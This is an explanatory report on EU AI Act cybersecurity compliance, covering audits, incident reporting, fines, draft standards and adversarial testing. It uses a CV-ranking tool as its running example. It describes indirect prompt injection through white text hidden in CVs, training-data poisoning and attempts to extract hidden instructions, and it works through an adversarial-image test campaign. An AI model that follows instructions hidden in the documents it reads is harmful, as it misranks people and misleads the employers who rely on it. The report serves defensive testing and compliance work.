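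Assessment by a notified body is more demanding. If the company also sells a face-recognition system and has not applied harmonised standards, it must use this kind of outside assessor. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the same kind of technical documentation and, where necessary, has full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

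An assessor who read the hidden-text report could ask, for instance, whether the engineer had tried more than one wording. For face recognition, the assessor could ask whether the tester had tried masks as well as printed photographs. If nothing else is sufficient, the notified body can also request access to the trained model and its parameters. It can refuse a certificate. After granting one, it carries out periodic audits and may test the system again during them.

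The provider chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment, which gives the assessor some commercial reason to be accommodating. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, Article 43(3) adds the high-risk requirements to the assessment under the product's own law. It also lets the notified body see test data and run tests. The 2026 amendment applied the rules on periodic audits to these products too. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so, provided it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

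### Monitoring and incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. The provider's plan for this monitoring forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template for the plan, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to the CV tool.

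The provider of the CV tool could count how often its filter removes text and have someone inspect a sample of the affected CVs. A sudden rise in removals would suggest that applicants had started sharing the trick. Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems, according to *Chapter IX*, Hannes Snellman's online copy of this part of the Act. For the CV tool, this could include chatbots that applicants use to find wording that raises their scores.

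Monitoring is better at detecting attempts that the filter blocks than attacks that succeed. If an applicant finds a new way to hide instructions, the recruiter sees a plausible list with an unremarkable candidate at the top and has no reason to complain. The provider needs a check that does not depend on complaints, such as having recruiters re-rank a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores.

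Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 3, a security failure counts as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

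One applicant using white text to rank higher probably does not meet this definition. If someone poisoned the training data so that the tool systematically ranked women lower, the result could be unlawful discrimination, and the provider would have to report it. The Commission has issued draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causality and when a provider becomes aware of an incident, according to a summary of the Commission's AI consultations by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

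After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore preserve the version that failed, together with its model and settings, so that an authority can repeat the attack.

### What an authority can demand

Suppose an employer finds hidden text in several successful applications and complains to the national market surveillance authority. Under Article 74, the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them for its work. The authority can read both test reports and examine the 500 CVs. It might find that the engineer used the same hidden sentence in every CV, which would make the 1.2% result much less impressive.

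Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and it must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

The authority can also gather its own evidence. Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and examine them. An official could open an account posing as an ordinary employer, upload CVs with hidden instructions and count how many reach the top five. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documentation is not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed.

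If one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually supervises the system. Article 75 makes exceptions, including for AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The maker of the CV tool licenses its model from another company, so a national authority supervises the tool. If the model supplier sold its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that one.

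### Fines

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main obligations. These obligations include meeting the requirements of Article 15, keeping the technical documentation and operating a quality management system. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%.

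For small and medium-sized companies, and now for small mid-caps, the lower of the two amounts applies. If the CV tool's maker is a small company with an annual turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for failing to meet Article 15 is €300,000, compared with €60 million for a large company with a turnover of €2 billion.

Article 99(4) sets fines for breaches of listed provisions, but the list omits Articles 72 (monitoring) and 73 (incident reporting). A provider that fails to monitor its system can still be fined, because Article 17 makes monitoring part of the quality management system. A single late incident report is less clearly covered, so whether it leads to a fine may depend on national penalty rules. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

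Authorities must also consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, and what the company did to limit the harm. Test reports can help or hurt a provider on both points. The two reports on the hidden-text attack show that the company found a weakness and reduced it. If the company had received the 8% result and sold the tool unchanged, the signed report would show that it knew about the weakness.

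### What a provider can get from its model supplier

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025 to show compliance. Its evaluation methods include red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing.

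These tests have a different purpose from the ones the CV tool needs. Article 55 concerns systemic risks, and the code focuses on dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. A model could do well in all of these tests and still follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

The provider of the CV tool may not see the results anyway. Article 53 requires model developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of that information, such as the model's architecture, its input formats and the origin of its training data. It does not include evaluation results or descriptions of adversarial testing, which Annex XI lists in the documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. Many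 developers publish some results voluntarily, though.

The provider can ask for more under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with the supplier on "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies covered by Article 25(4) and made breaches punishable under Article 99. However, Article 25(4) leaves the contents of the agreement to the two companies. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats this vagueness as useful flexibility but warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk systems if they find the obligations uncertain or excessive. CERRE's members include Microsoft and other technology companies with an interest in limiting those obligations. The concern is still plausible for a small customer, because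 a large supplier would lose little business by refusing it.

Trade secrets set a further limit, though the Act is inconsistent on this point. Article 25(5) protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article but does not mention paragraph 4. Recital 88, as Schnurr notes, calls for protecting suppliers' intellectual property and trade secrets. A supplier will probably rely on the recital when a customer asks for details of the model's training.

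A company may also have no direct contract with the model's developer. Schnurr describes companies that use a model through a cloud service and so have an agreement only with the cloud company. The cloud company may know little more about the model's training than its customer does.

The provider can attack the finished tool without the supplier's help by sending it any number of altered CVs. Its contract should allow this, because the supplier might otherwise mistake the test for abuse and suspend the account. Model poisoning is harder to test for, because the hidden trigger may be a phrase that nobody thinks to try, so the provider also needs to know where the model came from and how the supplier protected it. It needs advance notice of updates too, and preferably a period when the old version stays available for comparison.

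If the model is openly published, the provider can download and examine it directly, but may have nobody to ask about it. Article 53 excuses many open-source developers from preparing documentation for companies that build on their models. However, the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so in theory the provider needs a written agreement with a developer that may have only posted the model online.

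If an employer turns another company's system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general office assistants have good reason to include this restriction in their terms.

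National authorities have more power to obtain information than either kind of provider. If an authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could learn about a weakness in the language model this way even if the maker of the CV tool had asked about it without success.

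### Weak tests under self-assessment

Under internal control, the provider chooses the attacks, sets the threshold, decides how often to test and reviews the results. A company could test its tool with the same clumsy hidden instruction 500 times, record no successful attacks and file a complete, signed report, even though the tool might follow the first well-written hidden instruction it received. Critics of self-assessment can fairly say that nobody outside the company has to check for this before the tool starts ranking people.

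Defenders can point to the records, which are kept for ten years and identify the people responsible. An authority can read them, repeat the attack or buy access to the tool under a cover identity. A company that lies about its tests risks a separate fine. If it sells a vulnerable tool, it may have to withdraw it from the market, which could do more damage than the fine to a company with a single product.

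How well this works depends on how often authorities check the tests. Suppose the maker of the CV tool, which faces a maximum fine of €300,000, estimates a 5% chance that an authority will ever examine its security tests and impose that fine. The expected cost is €15,000, and a thorough adversarial test could easily cost more. Frequent inspections also seem unlikely in the first years, because the national authorities are new and member states were late in setting them up.

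The deterrents are strongest against missing or invented tests, which an authority can detect by comparing the file with the company's own procedures and logs. They are weaker against genuine tests that are too easy, because an official needs to know which attacks a competent tester would have tried to recognise such tests. The Act does not list those attacks, but a detailed harmonised standard could. Until one is available, the provider can make its report easier to judge by recording which attacks it tried, which it left out and why.

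The Act entitles employers to the instructions for use but not to the test reports. A large employer can still make the reports a condition of buying the tool, and have its own security staff read them before the tool processes any applicant's CV.

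## Standards and other laws that can show compliance

Article 15 leaves the provider to choose which attacks to test, which thresholds to set and which defences to use, and an authority may later disagree with those choices. EU law offers three ways to reduce this uncertainty: following a harmonised standard, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, or obtaining a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. In December 2026, none could yet show that the CV tool met all the cybersecurity requirements.

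### How a presumption of conformity works

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The Commission asks a standards organisation to write a standard, and experts from the national standards bodies draft it. For AI, the organisations are CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

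The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Until then, the standard has no legal effect. Afterwards, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes it meets the matching requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

Suppose an authority doubts the CV tool's defence against hidden text. Without a referenced standard, the provider has to explain why 500 test CVs and a 2% limit were appropriate. If it followed one, it can show that it did what the standard requires, and the authority then needs evidence that it did not or that the tool is still vulnerable. The provider still has to run any tests the standard requires, but it knows in advance which tests are enough.

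According to the European Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider applied. Following a standard on record keeping therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 15. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

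Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. However, a provider of a biometric system that doesn't apply the standards may have to pay a notified body to assess the system.

The Commission reviews each standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be reproducible and produce objectively verifiable results. Adversarial testing is harder to fit to these criteria than a test for lead in toy paint, because two skilled attackers rarely try the same things. A standard can specify the types of attack, the attacker's knowledge and the contents of the report, but it cannot easily ensure that two testers will find the same attack success rate.

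Even after the Commission approves a standard by publishing a reference to it, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Missed deadlines and the first harmonised standard

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed it. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

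In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Too little detail is a particular problem for small providers, because a standard that only requires them to "test appropriately" adds little to what the Act already requires.

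If the standards fall short, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications, which also carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage. It said it might instead issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance could help a provider choose its tests, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

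EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026. The Commission published its reference on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Its main use is to meet Article 17. The Commission considered an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose but rejected it, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

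For the CV tool, EN 18286 can support the provider's claim that it has proper procedures for testing and acting on the results, but not a claim that the tool resists attacks.

Accuracy and robustness are assigned to a different draft standard from cybersecurity. JTC 21 split its draft on trustworthiness, prEN 18229, into two parts. The first, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), includes record keeping, and the committee assigned accuracy and robustness to the second in its 2025 plans. A provider that wants a presumption of conformity with all of Article 15 will therefore need at least two standards.

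### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The draft European standard that deals with Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". JTC 21's working group on cybersecurity prepared it, and CEN submitted it for enquiry in May 2026. The free preview of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) contains the contents list, introduction, scope and part of the definitions. The wording of the requirements is only in the full draft, which is for sale.

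The scope closely follows Article 15(5), including the five targets and five actions. It also provides for "objective criteria" to decide whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria would help the provider of the CV tool, which has so far had to set its 2% limit by its own judgement.

The draft covers only cybersecurity problems specific to AI and leaves conventional security, such as protecting the servers and networks the system runs on, to other standards. Article 15(5) also covers an intruder who uses a stolen administrator's password, but most of the defences against that intruder are outside the draft's scope. If the Commission references the standard in this form, the presumption of conformity will cover only part of the cybersecurity requirement.

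Four principles govern how to interpret the draft:

- It applies to high-risk AI systems, and other AI systems can use it too.
- It complements conventional cybersecurity and does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight.
- Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation.
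- Nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so the draft aims for appropriate resilience and guarantees nothing against all possible attacks.

The third principle matters most to a company that builds on somebody else's model. The provider of the CV tool cannot examine the inner workings of a licensed language model for hidden triggers if the supplier refuses access. It could instead test how the model responds to many unusual phrases, limit what the model can do, and record why it chose this approach.

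There is a good case for this flexibility, because techniques for securing AI change quickly and a standard that required a particular defence could force providers to keep using it after attackers had learned to defeat it. But the provider is the first to decide whether a technique is attainable, and it has an incentive to call expensive ones unattainable. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system is sold. The Commission may also ask whether such a broad exception meets its own criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

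### Definitions that fill gaps in the Act

The Act does not define several terms in Article 15(5), and the draft standard defines some of them. These definitions cannot bind a court, but if the Commission references the standard, many providers and authorities will use them.

The most useful addition is prompt injection, which the Act does not mention. The draft defines "indirect prompt injection" as embedding instructions in data, such as documents, that an AI system later processes as input. Instructions hidden in a CV as white text fit this definition. "Direct prompt injection" covers instructions that someone gives the system openly, such as a recruiter typing in a chat window. The draft treats both as cybersecurity matters, which weakens any argument that a provider may leave them out of its tests.

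The definition of a confidentiality attack covers attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, training data or model parameters. An applicant who learned the CV tool's scoring instructions, for example, would know what to write in the next application.

In the draft, model poisoning means intentionally manipulating, for instance, a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components. This is broader than the Act's description and closer to how Nolte and colleagues use the term. Data poisoning also covers data that a system retrieves while in use. If the CV tool looked up job descriptions in a shared database, planting false ones there would count as data poisoning.

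The definition of a model flaw conflicts with its own note. It describes a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but the note says that model flaws exist independently of external attacks. Under a literal reading of the definition, a weakness would not be a flaw until somebody exploited it, which would be too late for a standard that calls for providers to prevent and detect flaws. The note's reading is more sensible, and the committee could resolve the conflict by writing "can be exploited".

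A more serious difficulty is how the draft defines risk. It copies the AI Act's general definition, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, but separately defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as potential loss or disruption, with a note about threats that "cause harm to an organization". When an applicant manipulates the CV tool, the main victims are other applicants, and the provider may lose nothing. A provider that assessed only harm to organisations would give this attack too little weight. The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, but the definition still deserves attention in the final text, given the Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001.

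### From circumstances to measures

The main clauses of the draft build on one another. A provider first works out how and where its system operates, then covers vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally protective measures, tests and records. The examples in this table are for the CV tool and do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Step | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Determine the relevant circumstances | Applicants write the files that the model reads |
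| 7 | Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities | The model cannot reliably tell a CV's contents from its operator's instructions |
| 8 | Identify threats | An applicant hides an instruction in white text |
| 9 | Determine the relevant risks | A better-qualified applicant loses an interview |
| 10 | Select and implement measures | A filter removes invisible text before the model reads the file |
| 11 | Verify and test | An engineer repeats the attack with the filter switched on |
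| 12 | Document | The file records the threat, the filter and the test results |

Clauses 7 and 8 each include a part that links vulnerabilities and threats to each other and to the measures. These links can reveal gaps that a list of tests would not. For example, if the provider has identified the theft of hiring records as a threat but has no measure to address it, the documentation will show this. It will also show any test that doesn't address an identified threat, which may have been included only because it was easy to run.

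The results of applying the draft feed into the risk-management system that the provider already runs under Article 9, rather than into a second one. The provider then weighs them against other risks. For example, removing invisible text as a security measure might also delete text that a screen reader uses, which could disadvantage applicants who prepared accessible files.

Clause 10 has 25 headings, one for each combination of the five targets and five actions in Article 15(5). It also has a separate part on threats to generative AI models, including large language models. A provider can use the headings as a checklist now, before the final text is available. The scope includes the words "where appropriate", as the Act does, so not every provider will necessarily need a measure for every heading.

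The draft also covers organisational measures, which Article 15(5) does not mention. Its scope includes "organizational and technical solutions", and its definition of a control includes both kinds. However, its annex of recommended organisational controls is only informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it. A separate annex on AI-specific assets is normative, which makes it part of the requirements.

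### The clause on testing

Clause 11, on verification and testing, runs for about three and a half pages. After the general requirements, its headings cover:

- life cycle triggers
- types of cybersecurity testing
- poisoning resistance testing
- adversarial testing
- confidentiality testing
- model or algorithm exploitation testing
- composite and red-team testing
- acceptance criteria

A provider that wants a presumption of conformity from prEN 18282 would have to address a clause that mentions adversarial testing, although Article 9 does not mention it. The draft's contents list does not show which tests are compulsory for which systems.

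The draft standard seems to use "adversarial testing" more narrowly than many security testers do, mainly for attacks through a model's inputs. It covers poisoning, confidentiality and red-teaming under separate headings, although testing for these also involves acting as an attacker. A provider that uses the term in its documentation should specify which attacks it means, because an authority using the standard may expect the narrower sense.

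The part on adversarial testing has four headings: general requirements, identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". The last is important because what the attacker knows affects the results, so a test report that omits it is hard to compare with any other. For example, a former employee who knows the CV tool's instructions could write hidden text to match them, while an applicant who has never seen the tool can only guess at useful wording.

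No heading in the contents list mentions regression testing. The closest is "life cycle triggers", which suggests events during a system's life that call for testing. A new version of the language model would be an obvious candidate, but the list does not name the events or show whether a provider would have to look for negative flips between the old and new versions.

The acceptance criteria, which decide whether a system passes, begin on the same page as four other headings, so there is little room for numerical limits for every kind of high-risk system. The committee would also struggle to justify a single figure, since a 2% attack success rate might be tolerable in a CV tool with a human reviewer but alarming in a lift. Providers will probably have to keep choosing and defending their own limits, even if the standard includes a method for doing so.

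### When the cybersecurity standard could be ready

National standards bodies collected comments on the draft over the summer of 2026. In Lithuania, the enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July. The Lithuanian entry for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the next stages as closure of the enquiry and submission to a formal vote. The European Parliament's briefing of 21 October still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

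In a catalogue entry from mid-2026, CEN-CENELEC expected to publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027. The Official Journal listed EN 18286 about three months after its publication in July. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would provide a presumption of conformity from about April 2027, more than seven months before the high-risk rules apply to the CV tool. If publication were delayed by six months, the standard would be listed in October, and providers would have about seven weeks to adapt their tests.

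The slower schedule is quite possible. The committee has missed both earlier deadlines, and a cybersecurity standard with tests and acceptance criteria is likely to be harder for the Commission to assess than one on management procedures.

The provider of the CV tool should start testing now. It can follow the draft's chain of steps and run tests under each relevant heading, then check the results against the final text when it is published. If the committee changes a requirement, the provider will probably have to repeat or extend some tests, but it will already have tested the tool once. It must not claim that the results show conformity with a European standard, because the draft may change and CEN-CENELEC forbids anyone to refer to it as a European standard.

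### The dispute over who writes the standards

Private organisations are writing rules that will help decide whether an AI system is lawful. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and that the public could not find out whose interests the experts represented. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the standards committee's minutes.

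The Commission replied that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. It also argued that the work needs technical knowledge from industry, whose members will be the main users of the standards. Both points are reasonable, but neither fully answers the complaint. A count of experts does not show who wrote the text or attended most of the meetings, and "independent" experts may have clients. The Commission acknowledged that it had no official statistics on affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

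A company that sells high-risk AI systems benefits from cybersecurity tests that are cheap to run and easy to pass, but it may also know better than anyone which tests are practical. Readers of clause 11 could judge its acceptance criteria more confidently if they knew who proposed them and which stricter alternatives the committee rejected.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Still, she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of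 EU standards for AI* (2026) made that request public two days later.

The decision does not delay the standards or change their legal effect. Separately, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once the Official Journal has referenced it, but maintains that drafts and minutes remain protected. A small provider should therefore be able to get the final cybersecurity standard from the Commission without buying it, but has to pay for the draft.

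### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start to apply to the CV tool. A product within its scope must comply whether or not it contains AI, and its Article 12 lets the provider of a high-risk AI system count that compliance toward the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

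Article 12 sets three conditions:

- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet Part II of the same annex.
- The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

If the system meets all three, the law deems it to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

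Part I of Annex I sets requirements such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, encryption, security updates and limiting the damage from an incident. The product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. Part II requires the manufacturer to list the product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of security. These tests continue after the sale, so they suit a system whose model changes.

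Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does not mention poisoning, adversarial examples or prompt injection. A CV tool could have strong passwords, encrypted files and timely updates and still follow an instruction in white text. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the cybersecurity risk assessment for such a product should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals are not binding, but the third condition in Article 12 of the CRA supports the same conclusion.

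It is safer to read "demonstrated" in the third condition as requiring evidence. If one sentence in the declaration were enough, a system could satisfy Article 15 without any test of the attacks that Article 15 names. If evidence is required, the provider still needs adversarial tests, and the Cyber Resilience Act mainly saves it from proving its conventional security twice. This would complement prEN 18282 well, since the draft standard leaves conventional security out.

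Article 12 expressly leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place, so the provider has to show both separately under the AI Act. Annex I sets requirements for a product's security but no standard for how well it does its job. For example, encryption and access controls would not stop the CV tool from misreading a two-column scan.

The CV tool may not be able to use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act applies to products and generally doesn't cover a cloud service that employers reach only through a web browser. If the provider supplies software that employers install, the Act covers that software and any remote processing by the provider that the software needs to work. Two companies with almost identical ranking models could therefore have different routes to compliance because only one distributes an app. The Act also excludes some products that have their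 own security rules, including medical devices and cars.

Where Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies, the provider normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment for the cybersecurity requirements too. The Cyber Resilience Act requires stricter assessment for certain products, listed as "important" or "critical" in its Annexes III and IV. On its own, the Article 12 rule would let a manufacturer of such a product avoid the outside assessor by adding a high-risk AI function and switching to internal control under the AI Act.

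Article 12(3) closes this loophole. Suppose a manufacturer builds an AI safety component for the electricity supply into a smart meter gateway, which passes data between meters and the companies that use it. The AI Act would allow internal control, but the Cyber Resilience Act lists these gateways as critical products. The manufacturer must therefore use the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures for that law's cybersecurity requirements, and can use internal control for the rest. For important products, the exception applies only where the Cyber Resilience Act requires more than self-assessment. In the lower class of important products, that depends on whether the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or an equivalent that the law recognises.

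Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late in the preparation period. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the first one's publication date as 18 November 2026, about a year before the main obligations begin. As under the AI Act, a standard published by a standards organisation creates a presumption of conformity only once it is referenced in the Official Journal.

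### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, allows the EU to create certification schemes for digital products, services and processes. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate or statement covers them. This applies only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference.

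The strength of the evidence depends on which of the Cybersecurity Act's three assurance levels applies: basic, substantial or high. At the basic level, the evaluation may consist of a review of the technical documentation, and a scheme can allow the manufacturer to do the assessment itself. At the substantial level, evaluators check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security functions work. Only the high level requires anything close to adversarial testing, because evaluators must also use penetration testing to assess whether the product can resist skilled attackers.

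The first European scheme, EUCC, has been available since February 2025 and offers the two upper levels. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer describes the threats to the product and the product's security functions in a document called a security target, and a laboratory evaluates the product against that document.

A certificate's value therefore depends heavily on what the security target contains. If the target for the CV tool lists only login, encryption and access rights, the laboratory may test these thoroughly without ever uploading a CV that contains hidden instructions. The certificate would be valid and useful for conventional security, but it would give no presumption that the tool meets the requirements on adversarial examples. Including prompt injection in the target would help, provided the laboratory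 had testers who knew how to attack a language model.

Frequent updates are another obstacle. Evaluators examine one version of a product, and the manufacturer must have significant changes assessed to keep the certificate valid. This suits a smart card that stays the same for years better than the CV tool, whose supplier may replace the language model before the provider recovers the cost of the evaluation. For most small providers of Annex III systems, Article 42(2) is likely to be more useful for certified components, such as a secure hardware module, than for the whole system. A component's certificate does not give the whole system a presumption of conformity, but the provider can cite it as evidence.

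### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, announced an AI security standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems, organised around 13 principles that cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Much of it is based on a voluntary code of practice from the UK government.

The standard requires developers to test the security of a model or system before releasing it, and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. Developers must also treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing and evaluation. Testers would therefore have to attack the CV tool again after the supplier replaced its language model, even if the screen that recruiters see had not changed.

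ETSI EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, even though it is a European standard. The Commission sent its standardisation request for high-risk AI to CEN and CENELEC, and EN 18286 is the only standard whose reference it has published for the Act. A provider that follows every provision of the ETSI standard must still prove that its system meets Article 15.

A provider can still use the standard as evidence. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a published European standard is a good indication of what that includes. An authority might reasonably ask why a provider had omitted one of the standard's baseline measures. The provider could have a sound reason, such as that its system does not learn from customers' data, but it would be in a weak position if it had never considered the measure.

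Customers can also write EN 304 223 into their contracts without waiting for prEN 18282. An employer buying the CV tool in early 2027 could require the provider to repeat its test attacks after every major update and share the findings. By December 2027, the provider would then have reports on several versions, but it would still have to explain why the attack success rates were low enough.

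## Adversarial testing with manipulated inputs

Researchers first developed input attacks against image classifiers. Testers of these models can limit how much an attacker may change an image, then state precisely what the model withstood. Text allows no comparable limit, so tests of the CV tool use looser measures and depend more on the tester's effort.

### One test campaign from start to finish

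Suppose a company makes an app that checks photographs of moles. A patient uploads a photograph, a model labels the mole "suspicious" or "harmless", and the patient's insurer pays for removal only if the label is "suspicious". Software like this is usually a medical device that a notified body must assess, so it would be high-risk under the Annex I route.

The provider starts by writing a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Here the attacker is a patient who wants the insurer to pay for removing a harmless mole and who controls only the uploaded file. A second threat model could cover someone who wants a suspicious mole labelled harmless, perhaps to get cheaper life insurance. That attack is probably rarer, but it could lead to a death, so the provider should test it separately instead of averaging the results of the two.

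What the attacker knows makes a large difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the attacker has the model itself and can examine its inner workings, sees only the scores it gives to each possible answer, or sees only the final answer. The patient has only the last of these. But if the model runs on the patient's phone, somebody could extract it and sell altered photographs to other patients. The provider should therefore test with full access, which also covers the case where a secret leaks later.

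Next, the provider chooses attacks that fit the threat model, perhaps using the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attacks should include a computer search for harmful pixel changes, as well as things a patient could do without expertise, such as changing the lighting or drawing on the mole with a pen.

The attacker's budget limits how much the input may change and how much effort the attack may use. For example, each brightness value in a photograph may move by at most 8 of its 255 levels, which a person would hardly notice, and the attack may run for at most 100 rounds of search per photograph. The provider should fix both limits before the run, because it could otherwise stop the attack as soon as the results looked bad.

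The tester then takes 1,000 photographs of harmless moles, none of which were used to develop the model. The app labels 940 of them correctly. The tester attacks those 940 and gets 340 labelled "suspicious", so 600 stay correct.

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that stay correct under every allowed change to the input. Nobody can try every change, so testers count the cases in which their attack failed. For the app, that is 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The attack success rate is 340 of 940, or 36%, because the tester didn't attack the 60 photographs that the app already got wrong. Dividing by 1,000 would give a success rate of 34%, so a test report should state which cases count as attempts.

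The report should also give the app's version, the threat model, both limits, the settings of each attack and the scoring rule. It should include failed attacks, because they show what the tester tried. The number of photographs affects how much confidence a reader can place in the percentages.

### Searching for the worst input

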